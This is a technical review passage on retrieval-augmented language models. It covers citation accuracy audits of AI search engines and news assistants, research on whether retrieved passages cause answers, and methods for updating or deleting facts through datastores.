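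The number of passages also affects accuracy and attribution. The best basic version of the retrieve-first system answered from a single passage and cited it. With 50 passages, the same kind of reader scored 53.3 on exact match instead of 41.1, but only 51.0% of its answers were attributable when it cited the top-ranked passage. Citing the highest-ranked passage that contained the answer raised this to 63.3%. A reader that combines many passages, as Atlas does, can therefore keep most of its accuracy and attribution, but only with a sensible rule for choosing which passage to cite.

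The retrieve-first system gave more attributable answers than answers that matched the reference, partly because exact match rejects valid answers that differ from the reference. Across all the systems tested, exact match and human attribution ratings had a correlation of only 0.45.

### AI search engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues applied their two scores to four commercial products in February and March 2023. They gave each product 1,450 queries, including real Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. The 34 annotators read the answers and the cited pages, and also rated how useful each answer seemed on a scale of 1 to 5.

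| Search engine | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7 | 72.7 | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5 | 74.5 | 4.50 |

Some of the failures were hard to spot. One answer credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first direct image of an exoplanet, but the NASA page it cited was about the first time researchers had used Webb to confirm that an exoplanet exists.

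Recall averaged 63.4% for Google queries with a short answer in Wikipedia, but 44.3% for the Oxford essay questions, which had no ready-made answer on the web. Liu and colleagues suggest that engines generate unsupported sentences when the search finds nothing that answers the question directly.

They also found that engines with more accurate citations tended to give answers that people rated as less useful, with a correlation of −0.96. This is weak evidence on its own, because it comes from the averages of only four products, whose usefulness ratings differ by less than 0.3 points. The explanation is more convincing. Bing Chat copied heavily from its sources, and copied text is nearly always supported by its source. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution, which were accurately cited but barely relevant.

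Rashkin and colleagues found that a summariser that only copied sentences from news articles passed the AIS test 99% of the time, compared with 54% for summaries by the journalists themselves, who had probably added things they knew from elsewhere. A high attribution score therefore doesn't guarantee a good answer.

### News answers in 2025

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the BBC. It is one of the largest international audits of how assistants answer news questions. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions about the news, in 14 languages. They collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and 271 journalists rated 2,709 of them. A sourcing problem counted as "significant" if it materially affected the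 quality of the sourcing.

| Assistant | Answers with significant sourcing problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 72 |
| ChatGPT | 24 |
| Copilot | 15 |
| Perplexity | 15 |
| All four | 31 |

Without Gemini, the average would be about 18%. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it used a phrase such as "according to Radio France" but linked to a different organisation or gave no link. No other assistant did so in more than 4% of answers. The prompts may have encouraged this, because each one asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible.

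The other assistants had problems too. ChatGPT gave detailed figures on Chinese exports, many of which were in neither of its two sources. Copilot and ChatGPT both produced plausible links to pages that didn't exist. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, but answered that, according to the site, he had not. For another answer, it listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. The other six included articles on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that look thorough but don't support the claims.

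These rates aren't comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, because the EBU counted whole answers and its definition of a sourcing problem includes missing links as well as unsupported claims. The graders worked for broadcasters that want stricter rules for AI companies, but they didn't know which assistant had written an answer, and project teams checked every problem the graders rated as significant.

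The assistants were improving at the time. In the BBC's part of the study, 37% of answers had a significant problem of any kind, down from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now well out of date, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the figures in July 2026, along with a survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news.

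Most evidence on newer models comes from harder questions. In Fan and colleagues' *HalluHard*, for example, the cited sources often did not support the models' claims, even when the models could search.

Other audits from 2026 examine which pages assistants cite. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines, ran the cited pages through a tool that detects AI-written text, and found AI-generated pages among the sources of all four. Such tools make mistakes, but the result shows a limit of citation scores, since an AI-written page can fully support a false statement. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns that the pages a system cites can differ from the pages it visits, so the displayed citations are not a complete record of what it retrieved.

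Citations can also go wrong in research agents, because several components pass text to one another before the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) separates claims that the earlier text doesn't support from claims that have support but lost their citations. Both lower citation recall, but only the first kind is a hallucination.

### Can a program do the checking?

Human checking is slow. In a study by Rashkin and colleagues, experienced annotators took over a minute for each conversational answer and more than four minutes for each summary. Many studies therefore automate the check. Bohnet and colleagues, for example, used a T5 model with 11 billion parameters, trained to detect whether one text implies another.

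Its average scores for whole systems correlated closely with the human ratings (0.96), but it agreed with them much less on individual questions. This can happen because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in the average. A judge that wrongly accepts 10 answers in 100 and wrongly rejects another 10 gets the average exactly right but is wrong about 20 answers.

The judge's averages were also biased. It scored the weaker systems lower than people did, so the gap between the best basic method and the page-address method was 25 points in its scores but 19.5 in the human ratings. It was less reliable when it was used to select the passages. Human raters scored those systems lower than the judge's usual accuracy would predict, because its top-scoring passage was not always the one people preferred.

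Newer judges built on large language models may do better. The one in *HalluHard* disagreed with human annotators on 12% of its decisions about support, about as often as two of Rashkin and colleagues' annotators disagreed with each other. The material was different, so the comparison is rough. Such a judge is good enough to compare systems with clearly different scores, but anyone relying on a particular claim should still check the source.

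### Do citations make people trust wrong answers?

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people answers from a commercial chatbot with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random.

Participants who checked the citations reported less trust. They may have lost confidence when they saw the sources, or they may have checked because they were already suspicious. The experiment varied the citations, not the truth of the answers, so it doesn't directly measure trust in false answers. But if a random link makes an answer more convincing, it probably does so for false answers too.

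Most users probably don't check the cited sources. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). A survey covered in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) links trust in an answer to the news brands it cites. If trust does depend on those brands, Gemini's tendency to name a broadcaster without linking to it would have been especially misleading, because the familiar name reassured readers who had no page to check.

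*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link each key claim to specific evidence and show where sources contradict each other, so that readers can check claims easily. If a link goes to a whole report or a broadcaster's front page, the reader has to search for the relevant sentence, and there may not be one.

False citations can also reduce trust in the source they name. In a BBC survey that the EBU cites, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

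## Did the retrieved passage cause the answer?

Retrieved text can clearly cause an answer, because a model often follows a passage that contradicts what is stored in its weights. But when the passage and the weights agree, as they often do on well-known facts, no existing method can reliably determine which of them produced a particular answer. Readers can't determine this from seeing the passage or a citation to it either.

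### What each design exposes

In REALM, the answer's probability is a sum over passages, so we can calculate exactly how much each passage contributes. In the earlier three-passage example, the terms were 0.12, 0.15 and 0.03, so passage B contributes half of the 0.30 total.

A passage's share of the sum doesn't measure whether it caused the answer, however. Suppose the reader has the answer stored in its parameters and gives it a probability of 0.9 whatever passage it receives. A passage with a retrieval probability of 0.5 would still account for half of the total, although removing it would not change the answer. Comparing a passage with REALM's null document shows whether the passage made the answer more likely, but not how. The reader may have used what the passage states, or it may only have picked up a name that appears in it.

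kNN-LM mixes two separate predictions, so its output splits cleanly. In the "Carmen" example, the datastore supplied 0.156 of the final probability of 0.28, or about 55%. But without the datastore the language model would get full weight, and "Carmen" would still have a probability of 0.167. The datastore therefore raised the probability by only 0.11. Both figures are exact, and one can trace the datastore's part to particular tokens in particular documents. What stays hidden is why the model's vector for the sentence lay close to those entries.

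RETRO and Atlas process the retrieved text in the network's inner layers, so their outputs have no such split. Attention weights are the nearest substitute. To train Atlas's retriever, Izacard and colleagues adjusted these weights for the size of each token's vector. The adjusted weights still ignore the vector's direction, so two large contributions could cancel out.

The encoders in both models process each passage together with the user's text, so the vectors they produce also contain information from that text and from the encoder's weights. Strong attention to a passage's vectors may therefore have little to do with what the passage states.

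### What Atlas had retrieved when it was right

Izacard and colleagues inspected the passages that Atlas had retrieved for 50 MMLU questions it answered correctly:

| What the passages contained | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Partly useful background | 44% |
| All the information needed | 26% |
| Nothing obviously useful | 28% |
| The question word for word, with its answer | 2% |

For 14 of the 50 questions, the inspectors found nothing in the passages that explained Atlas's correct answer. Atlas may have had the answer stored in its parameters, used a clue that the inspectors missed, or guessed. A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

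The 13 questions whose passages contained all the information needed don't prove that the passages caused the answers. A closed-book T5 of the same size scored 36% on this exam, so Atlas could probably have answered some of those questions without retrieval. The inspection also covered only correct answers, so it doesn't show how often Atlas retrieved equally good passages and still answered incorrectly. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether good passages produce correct answers.

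### Changing the answer in the passage

A more direct test is to change the passage and see whether the answer changes. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues did this in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) by entity substitution. They replaced the answer in a passage with another name of the same type, which creates a knowledge conflict. If a passage now gives Rome as the capital of France, a model that answers "Rome" must have used the passage, and one that answers "Paris" almost certainly used its weights. The memorization ratio summarises the results:

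$$M_R = \frac{f_{\text{stored}}}{f_{\text{stored}} + f_{\text{passage}}}$$

Here $f_{\text{stored}}$ and $f_{\text{passage}}$ count the answers that match the model's stored knowledge and the altered passage. Other answers don't count.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, ran a version of this test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They used only questions for which the model gave the stored answer without any passage. The table shows its answers to 113 questions with different kinds of passage:

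| Passage | Stored answer (%) | Substituted answer (%) | Other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the stored answer | 99.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Gives a substituted answer | 31.0 | 63.7 | 5.3 |
| Same, paraphrased | 34.5 | 64.6 | 0.9 |
| Same, with the text shuffled | 60.2 | 31.9 | 8.0 |
| Unrelated | 88.5 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| Evidence for both answers | 64.6 | 7.1 | 28.3 |

With the ordinary substituted passage, the memorization ratio was about 33%. Paraphrasing the passage made almost no difference and shuffling it halved the effect, so the model was responding largely to what the passage meant. But even with shuffled text, the model answered with the substituted name rather than the original almost a third of the time, so the name's presence alone seems to have some influence.

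The rate also depends heavily on the questions. On a larger set built from PopQA, the same model followed the altered passage 94% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 93% of the time.

Entity substitution shows what a model does with an altered passage, but the model's original answer may not have come from the original passage. A model could recall "Paris" from its weights whenever the passage agrees and still switch to "Rome" when the passage is altered to say "Rome".

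### Tracing the copy through Atlas

Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, combined entity substitution with causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through one part of a system. They gave Atlas's reader a single passage, a template sentence such as "The capital of Iran is Tehran." They kept about 1,250 questions that Atlas answered correctly both with and without the passage, so the answer could have come from either the passage or the model's parameters.

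The procedure runs the reader three times for each question:

1. Run it with the original passage, and record the probabilities of "Tehran" and of a substitute such as "Rome".
2. Replace "Tehran" with "Rome" in the passage, run the reader again, and save its internal vectors.
3. Go back to the original passage, but during this run overwrite the vector at one token position and layer with the one saved from the second run.

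The outcome is the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities:

$$Y = \log \frac{P(\text{substitute} \mid \text{passage})}{P(\text{true answer} \mid \text{passage})}$$

The total effect is the change in $Y$ between the first run and the second. In an invented example, the reader assigns "Tehran" a probability of 0.90 and "Rome" 0.01 when given the original passage, so $Y$ is −4.5. With the altered passage, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.80, so $Y$ rises to 2.1 and the total effect is 6.6. If the reader ignored the passage, the total effect would be zero.

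The indirect effect is the change in $Y$ between the first run and the third. In the third run, everything comes from the "Tehran" passage except the one overwritten vector. If the output still moves towards "Rome", that vector carries the information the reader copies.

Farahani and Johansson found that Atlas tended strongly to copy from the passage. The indirect effect was concentrated on the answer's own tokens in the passage and close to zero for the words around them. The feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, mattered more than attention, especially in the middle of the network. They suggest that these layers convert the encoder's representation of the copied name into one the decoder can use. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it directly.

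To find out what makes Atlas copy from a passage, the researchers left "Rome" in place and added random noise to the vectors for the subject ("Iran") or the relation ("the capital of"). They then restored the clean vectors a few at a time and measured how far the output moved back towards "Rome". The subject and relation tokens affected the output mainly in the early layers, and the answer tokens mainly in the later ones. This suggests that the reader determines whether the passage is relevant before it copies the answer. On average, the subject and the relation mattered about equally.

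The judgment of relevance can be crude. Here are Atlas's answers to "What is the capital of Sweden?" with five misleading passages:

| Passage | Names Sweden | Mentions a capital | Answer (probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Sweden." | Yes | Yes | Milan (0.95) |
| "Milan became well-known in Sweden since 1634." | Yes | No | Milan (0.98) |
| "In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Italy." | No | Yes | Stockholm (0.64) |
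| "Milan has been the capital since 1634." | No | Yes | Stockholm (0.51) |
| "Milan became well-known since 1634." | No | No | Stockholm (0.67) |

Atlas was most confident in "Milan" when the passage said only that Milan was well known in Sweden. The passage caused that answer without supporting it. It doesn't mention a capital, so a user who saw it would have no reason to expect the answer.

This is good evidence about how Atlas behaves on average, but the conditions were simple. Atlas normally combines 20 or more passages, and most of them don't state the answer in one clear sentence. Passages from Atlas's own retriever gave similar results, but Farahani and Johansson had first filtered out any with more than one subject or possible answer. They also caution that Atlas was trained on passages of varying quality, so models that only receive text in a prompt may evaluate relevance differently.

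### Models that receive passages in the prompt

Most current systems use decoder-only models, which process the passage and the question as one text. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) studied two small models of this kind, Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion). The models had to complete factual sentences such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of". For each sentence, GPT-4 wrote a context that contained the correct answer once.

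Without a context, models of this kind usually recall a fact through the subject's last token, here the end of "Space Needle". Wadhwa and colleagues corrupted the input and then restored the feed-forward layers' output at that token. In Llama-2, this raised the answer's probability by 0.2 without a context but by less than 0.04 with one. When they blocked attention from the end of the sentence to the subject in the query, the answer's probability fell by less than 5%. Blocking attention to the answer in the context lowered it by 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2.

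They conclude that the models take a "shortcut" and barely use their stored knowledge when a context is available. The result agrees in direction with the Atlas study, but the effect sizes are uncertain because the restoration test used only 50 prompts and corrupted more of the input when there was a context. The context presumably names the Space Needle too, so the model could still have started recalling the fact from that mention.

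A companion paper by the same group, *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024), reports that the effect at the subject's last token fell about tenfold in Llama-2, compared with fivefold in the first paper. It also attributes the drops of 20% and 25% to blocking the subject when there is no context.

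Larger models also fail to use their stored knowledge when they have a passage. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, wrote questions that need one fact from the context and one from the model's memory. In one simple example, the context says that Z-man was born on Earth, and the question is what shape Z-man's home planet is. The researchers first checked that each model had memorized the missing fact.

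On biology questions of this kind, GPT-4o chose "unknown" 36% of the time with no context and 60% of the time with the helpful but incomplete context. Llama 3.1-70B's rate rose from 24% to 63%. With both facts in the context, the rates fell to 8% for GPT-4o and almost zero for Llama. OpenAI's o1-preview, by contrast, chose "unknown" less often with the incomplete context than with none.

A passage can therefore change an answer by what it leaves out. If GPT-4o answers "unknown" because the context gives only half of the information it needs, the context caused that answer, but no sentence in the context supports it. Telling GPT-4o that the context was insufficient and that it should use its own knowledge lowered the rate to 27%, so the passage had kept the model from using knowledge it already had.

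### When the passage and the weights agree

In the Berlin example, deleting the document wouldn't change the answer even if the model had copied it from there, because the weights can also supply it. Replacing "Berlin" with "Munich" would show whether the model follows a contradictory document, which is a different situation. Both tests compare outputs, and here the document and the weights give the same answer.

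Researchers have therefore looked for a trace of the source in the model's internal vectors. An earlier paper from May 2026, also by Yu, Xing and colleagues and also titled *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compared these vectors with and without a document in the prompt. A classifier then used the difference to tell whether the document had been in the model's training data. Across nine models it reached an AUC of 0.71 to 0.95. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

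The labels were weak, though, because the researchers counted Wikipedia text from before March 2017 as training data and text from after January 2018 as new, and old and new text can differ in many other ways. In their October paper, Yu and colleagues used models with published training data, so they could verify what each model had been trained on. The AUC was 0.505 to 0.510 for five Pythia models and 0.508 for an OLMo model. The tests differ in other respects, and the OLMo experiment was too small to rule out a weak signal. Still, the first classifier had most likely learned to recognise other differences between the old and new text.

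A model can have trained on a document and still take its answer from the prompt, so even a perfect detector of training data wouldn't show whether the retrieved passage caused the answer.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, created cases where a model could get a name from only one source. If the model could recall the name without help, they removed it from the passage, so the model had to use its memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the model had to read it. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal vectors to tell the two cases apart.

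The best probes had F1 scores of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers that saw only the text scored about 0.66, so differences in wording explain some but not most of the result. Without retraining, the main probe was 92% to over 99% accurate on other datasets. When the researchers paired questions the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, the probe classified 92% of the answers as coming from memory, so it wasn't just detecting that a passage was present.

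When the passage and the model's memory could both supply the answer, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage. That fits the evidence that models rely more on the passage, but nobody can check it because there is no independent record of where those answers came from. When the passage contained the correct answer in an unrelated context, the probe's accuracy fell to 72%, and a more complex probe's fell to 54%. The presence of the correct answer in the passage can evidently mislead the probes, and it is always present when passage and memory agree, which is a reason to doubt the 87.1% figure.

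A probe may predict well by picking up something other than the mechanism. In Yu and colleagues' substitution tests, the size of the change in Llama's internal vectors predicted whether it would follow the passage with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.59 for a particular direction of change. But pushing the vectors along that direction switched 24 of 110 answers from the stored answer to the passage's, while a push of equal size based on magnitude alone switched none.

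### How a model decides to cite

A model's citation of a passage does not prove that the passage caused the answer. In an experiment on post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

Van Dort and Heuss looked for the mechanism that determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cites a document. They gave the model a question and one document, and told it to cite the document only if the answer came from there. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the document either said that Kampala is the capital or stated an unrelated fact. They measured how much more likely the model was to open a citation than to end the sentence after it had named the capital. They then swapped internal vectors between the runs with each document, much as Farahani and Johansson had done, to find which vectors changed that likelihood.

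Citation depended heavily on matching names. An early layer added information to the vector for "Uganda" in the document, and the network passed this information to "Uganda" in the question. The question's text was identical in both runs, but swapping the vector for "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation. Many other components contributed, and no single component could produce a citation by itself. Corrupting one attention component in the middle of the network removed over 60% of the citation behaviour.

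Van Dort and Heuss found that the answer's own vector was not among the strongest influences on the decision to cite, although it would be expected to be central if a citation recorded the use of a document. They could also change the citations with little effect on the answers. Amplifying the relevant components by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations, and weakening others removed 9 of 13 unjustified citations.

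These results suggest, but don't prove, that the model produces the answer and the citation by partly separate processes. Van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so the two processes may overlap. They also studied only one small model, mostly with a single document. With several documents, the model cited exactly the right set only 0.1% of the time, and amplifying the same components raised this to 2.4%.

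If matching names is enough to trigger a citation, a model could cite a document about the right subject even when the answer came from its weights. Readers could still use the citation to decide where to check the answer.

### Building the trace into the model

All of these methods try to explain a network not designed to be explained. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, changed the network instead. Their model, PRISM, predicts without looking anything up. It has a bank of learned vectors called prototypes, and training keeps each one close to the vectors of real passages in the training data.

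At each position, an ordinary transformer computes a final vector $z$, which a matrix $W$ turns into scores for every possible next token. PRISM first splits $z$ into a small number of prototypes $p_i$ and a remainder $r$:

$$Wz = Wr + \sum_i a_i\, W p_i$$

The weight $a_i$ depends on how similar $z$ is to the prototype. Because the scores are sums, one can calculate exactly how much each prototype added to each candidate token. For the sentence "Timmy learned that even if something breaks, it can be fixed with a little", one prototype mainly supports "bit", another supports "help", and a third supports words such as "love" and "care". PRISM can show the training passages closest to each prototype.

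The prototypes do affect the output. In a small test model, removing them increased the prediction error over ten times as much as removing the remainder. In the 1.6-billion-parameter version, Ley and colleagues linked 86 of the 16,384 prototypes to sexual content and suppressed them. The average score for such content fell from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 2, and text quality didn't change. The design reduces accuracy only slightly. With equal training, this version of PRISM matched an ordinary model on one dataset and was 2.4 points behind on another.

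But the sum explains only the last step. The transformer has already computed $z$ in the usual opaque way, and $z$ determines which prototypes become active. Ley and colleagues acknowledge this and propose adding prototypes to earlier layers. The training passages that PRISM displays are only the nearest examples of a pattern. Showing that they caused a prediction would require removing them, retraining the model and comparing its predictions, which the researchers leave to future work.

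Therefore, neither REALM nor PRISM explains the computation that turns text into an answer. Both provide exact values, but REALM's passage probabilities describe a choice made before the reader model runs, and PRISM's prototype weights describe what happens after almost all the computation is done.

The visible passages are still useful because people can edit them. Someone who maintains a datastore can change a passage, ask the question again and see whether the answer changes, without knowing anything about the network's internal vectors. However, this tests only the questions they think to ask.

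## Can facts be updated or deleted without retraining?

Updating a datastore changes most of a model's answers without retraining, but deleting a passage doesn't guarantee the fact is gone. The same fact may appear elsewhere in the datastore, and the model may have learned it during training. Some newer designs keep certain texts or facts out of the weights, which makes deletion more reliable but has drawbacks.

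### Swapping Atlas's Wikipedia

Izacard and colleagues tested updating with fill-in-the-blank questions whose answers changed between 2017 and 2020. For example, the answer to "Theo Walcott plays for ___" was Arsenal in 2017 and Everton in 2020. They fine-tuned Atlas on 248 questions with 2017 answers and a 2017 copy of Wikipedia, then tested it on 806 other questions. Next they replaced the datastore with a 2020 Wikipedia and left the weights alone. They also ran the experiment in the opposite direction, and fine-tuned a closed-book T5 of the same size for comparison. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched each year's reference:

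| Fine-tuned on | Wikipedia used in the test | Atlas, 2017 answers | Atlas, 2020 answers | T5, 2017 answers | T5, 2020 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 answers | 2017 | 57.7 | 1.5 | 12.1 | 2.9 |
| 2017 answers | 2020 | 10.2 | 53.1 | 12.1 | 2.9 |
| 2020 answers | 2017 | 50.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| 2020 answers | 2020 | 3.5 | 60.5 | 4.8 | 3.6 |

Swapping the datastore worked well in both directions. T5 has no datastore to replace, and even fine-tuning it on 2020 answers hardly helped, probably because its pre-training text predated 2020.

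With its datastore updated to 2020 Wikipedia, Atlas still gave the 2017 answer to 10.2% of the questions (about 82). Some of these answers may have come from the new datastore, since a 2020 article on Walcott would still mention Arsenal. But with the same datastore, the version fine-tuned on 2020 answers gave old answers only 3.5% of the time, so the difference must come from the fine-tuning. The test questions weren't in the training set, so the 248 training examples probably didn't teach Atlas these particular answers. They may have taught it to prefer older facts in its weights, or passages about the past.

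The reverse swap is slightly clearer evidence of stored knowledge. When given a 2017 Wikipedia, which can't include a transfer that happened later, the version fine-tuned on 2020 answers still gave the 2020 answer 4.2% of the time. A few of these could be lucky guesses.

The test questions follow fixed templates that Atlas had been trained on, and each asks for a single fact. They don't show whether an update carries over to related questions, such as where Walcott plays his home games. Izacard and colleagues also replaced the whole of Wikipedia, so most articles on a subject changed together. The experiment doesn't cover the harder problem of correcting one passage while several others remain outdated.

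### Adding, correcting and deleting

Adding a fact is the easiest change. The maintainer embeds a new passage with the existing passage encoder and adds it to the index. The retriever must still find the passage and the reader must use it, but usually nothing contradicts it.

Correcting a fact in one passage may leave the old version in other passages and in the model's weights. The model may then answer with either version.

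Deleting a fact is harder than adding or correcting one, because the model must be left with no way to recover it. The fact may survive in another copy, in a paraphrase, in other facts that imply it, or in the model's weights. A maintainer can check an addition or a correction by asking a few questions, but a model that fails to answer a question after a deletion may still answer it when it is worded differently.

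### RETRO's argument for deletion

Borgeaud and colleagues acknowledge that a model with access to its training data can copy private text from it. They argue that retrieval also offers a remedy, "obliteration of the retrievable data at inference time". If some of the data causes biased or toxic outputs, the maintainer can also filter it out of the datastore after training.

This would stop RETRO from retrieving the deleted passages, but its weights may still contain the deleted information, because RETRO also trains on the collection it retrieves from. With retrieval switched off, RETRO predicts text nearly as well as an ordinary model, so it has evidently learned much of what an ordinary model learns. But that result is an average over all kinds of text, so it doesn't show whether a particular person's address is in the weights.

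The other problem is that deleted text can remain in other documents. The researchers removed the WikiText-103 test articles from their copy of Wikipedia, but some of the text remained elsewhere in the database, which partly explains RETRO's implausibly low perplexity on that benchmark. A person who asked for a Wikipedia biography to be removed could face the same problem.

Borgeaud and colleagues also suggest training future models with differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect the result. This could keep private information out of the weights, with the private text stored only in the datastore, and would make the argument for deletion much stronger.

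### SILO: keeping risky text out of training

In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) took the simpler approach of never training on text that someone might want removed. Their main model has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on public-domain text and permissively licensed software. Code and legal documents made up 86% of this training data. Copyrighted books, news, private emails and clinical notes go only in the datastore. The system draws on the datastore either through kNN-LM, which mixes in predictions from retrieved tokens, or by adding a retrieved block of text to the prompt.

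Min and colleagues point out that text removed from the datastore is guaranteed not to contribute to later predictions, because the model was never trained on it. But this guarantee doesn't extend to the facts in the text. A court judgment in the training data could contain the same personal detail as a deleted news article.

*SILO Language Models* tests removal with the seven Harry Potter novels. It measures how well SILO predicts the text of each novel, once with the other six in the datastore and once with none of the seven. The comparison model is Pythia, an open model of similar size that was trained on a collection including these books.

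| Model | Average perplexity on the seven novels |
|---|---|
| SILO without a datastore | 17.4 |
| SILO, Harry Potter removed from the datastore | 16.5 |
| SILO, the other six novels in the datastore | 12.9 |
| Pythia | 10.1 |

Removing the other Harry Potter novels from the datastore eliminated 3.6 of the 4.5 points of improvement it had provided. The rest of the improvement came from other books. SILO had been using the removed novels to predict names such as "Azkaban", the wizards' prison, and no longer had a source for them. The experiment didn't test whether the model could still answer questions about the plot, or whether reviews and quotations elsewhere in the datastore would help it do so.

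Without a datastore, SILO did considerably worse than Pythia on eight kinds of text that were mostly unlike SILO's training data, with an average perplexity of 19.0 compared with 11.3. Adding kNN-LM retrieval reduced SILO's perplexity to 12.0, which closed about 90% of the gap. On ten classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, SILO with kNN-LM averaged 71.1% and Pythia 70.8%.

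The average perplexity combines very different results for different kinds of text. SILO with kNN-LM did better than Pythia on news, at 8.0 against 12.0, but much worse on books, at 17.4 against 12.6. Each datastore also contained the same kind of text as the test, which favours retrieval. Pythia improves with a datastore too, so the restricted training still worsens perplexity when both models have one.

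Putting the retrieved text in the prompt, as most current systems do, reduced SILO's average perplexity only to 16.9. A model trained on little news is apparently not very good at using a news article in its prompt. kNN-LM depends less on the model's own predictions, but it is slow. On Wikipedia text, SILO processed about 1,830 tokens a second without retrieval, 420 with text in the prompt, and 71 with kNN-LM using its fastest search setting and a billion-token datastore. The test machine had slow storage, so the gap may be smaller on other machines.

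### Limited-memory models: keeping single facts out

SILO excludes whole documents from training. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, train on the documents but try to keep individual facts out of the weights. An annotation model goes through the training text and inserts database lookups. In a sentence about Napoleon's birth, it inserts a lookup for "Napoleon" and "Birth Date" just before the date, followed by the value that the database returns, "August 15, 1769". Training then minimises

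$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t \notin V} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $V$ contains the positions of the returned values and the markers that close the lookups. The model gets no reward for predicting a returned value. It does have to predict the date in the sentence itself, but by then it has received the value and only needs to copy it, so it has little reason to memorise the date. Facts that the annotator misses go into the weights as usual.

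A maintainer deletes a fact by removing its database entry. Zhao and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark with 4,000 questions and answers on 200 fictional authors. The model must forget 5% of this data and end up indistinguishable from a model trained only on the other 95%. A statistical test compares the two models, and a p-value above 0.05 counts as success. Such a p-value means the test found no clear difference, which doesn't prove that there is none.

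Deleting the entries passed the test with no loss of general performance. NPO, a leading method that trains a model to avoid the unwanted answers, made the model worse at other tasks.

TOFU is an easy case for this design, though, because its authors are invented. Zhao and colleagues trained an existing 1-billion-parameter Llama model to use lookups, instead of testing the models they had pre-trained from scratch. Llama could not have learned about the invented authors beforehand, whereas it may well have memorised facts about real ones. The researchers also assumed that the database held everything the model needed to forget. The result shows that their training can keep new facts out of the weights, but not that it removes old ones.

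### What is left in the weights

Switching the database off gives a rough measure of what the weights contain. On T-REx, a test in which models complete factual statements, Zhao and colleagues' 382-million-parameter model scored 58.1 with the database and 38.5 without it. An ordinary model trained on the same text scored 52.0. Some of the 38.5 is probably guesswork, since a model can often complete "is an Indian ___" with "actor" even if it has stored nothing about the person.

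*Co-LMLM*, the 2026 successor, stores free-text phrases instead of entries with a fixed format. It also passed the TOFU test through deletions alone. With lookups blocked, its 360-million-parameter model compares with an ordinary one as follows:

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 | 11.9 |
| *Co-LMLM*, lookups blocked | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

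*Co-LMLM* concludes that the knowledge has moved out of the model's weights, because blocking lookups lowers every score by at least 15 points. But that mainly shows how much the model relies on its database. Comparing it with an ordinary model better shows what its weights lack, and those results are mixed. Without lookups, the model answers far fewer TriviaQA questions than the ordinary model but nearly as many PopQA questions, and its biographies are more accurate (FActScore). Both models may be guessing common answers on PopQA.

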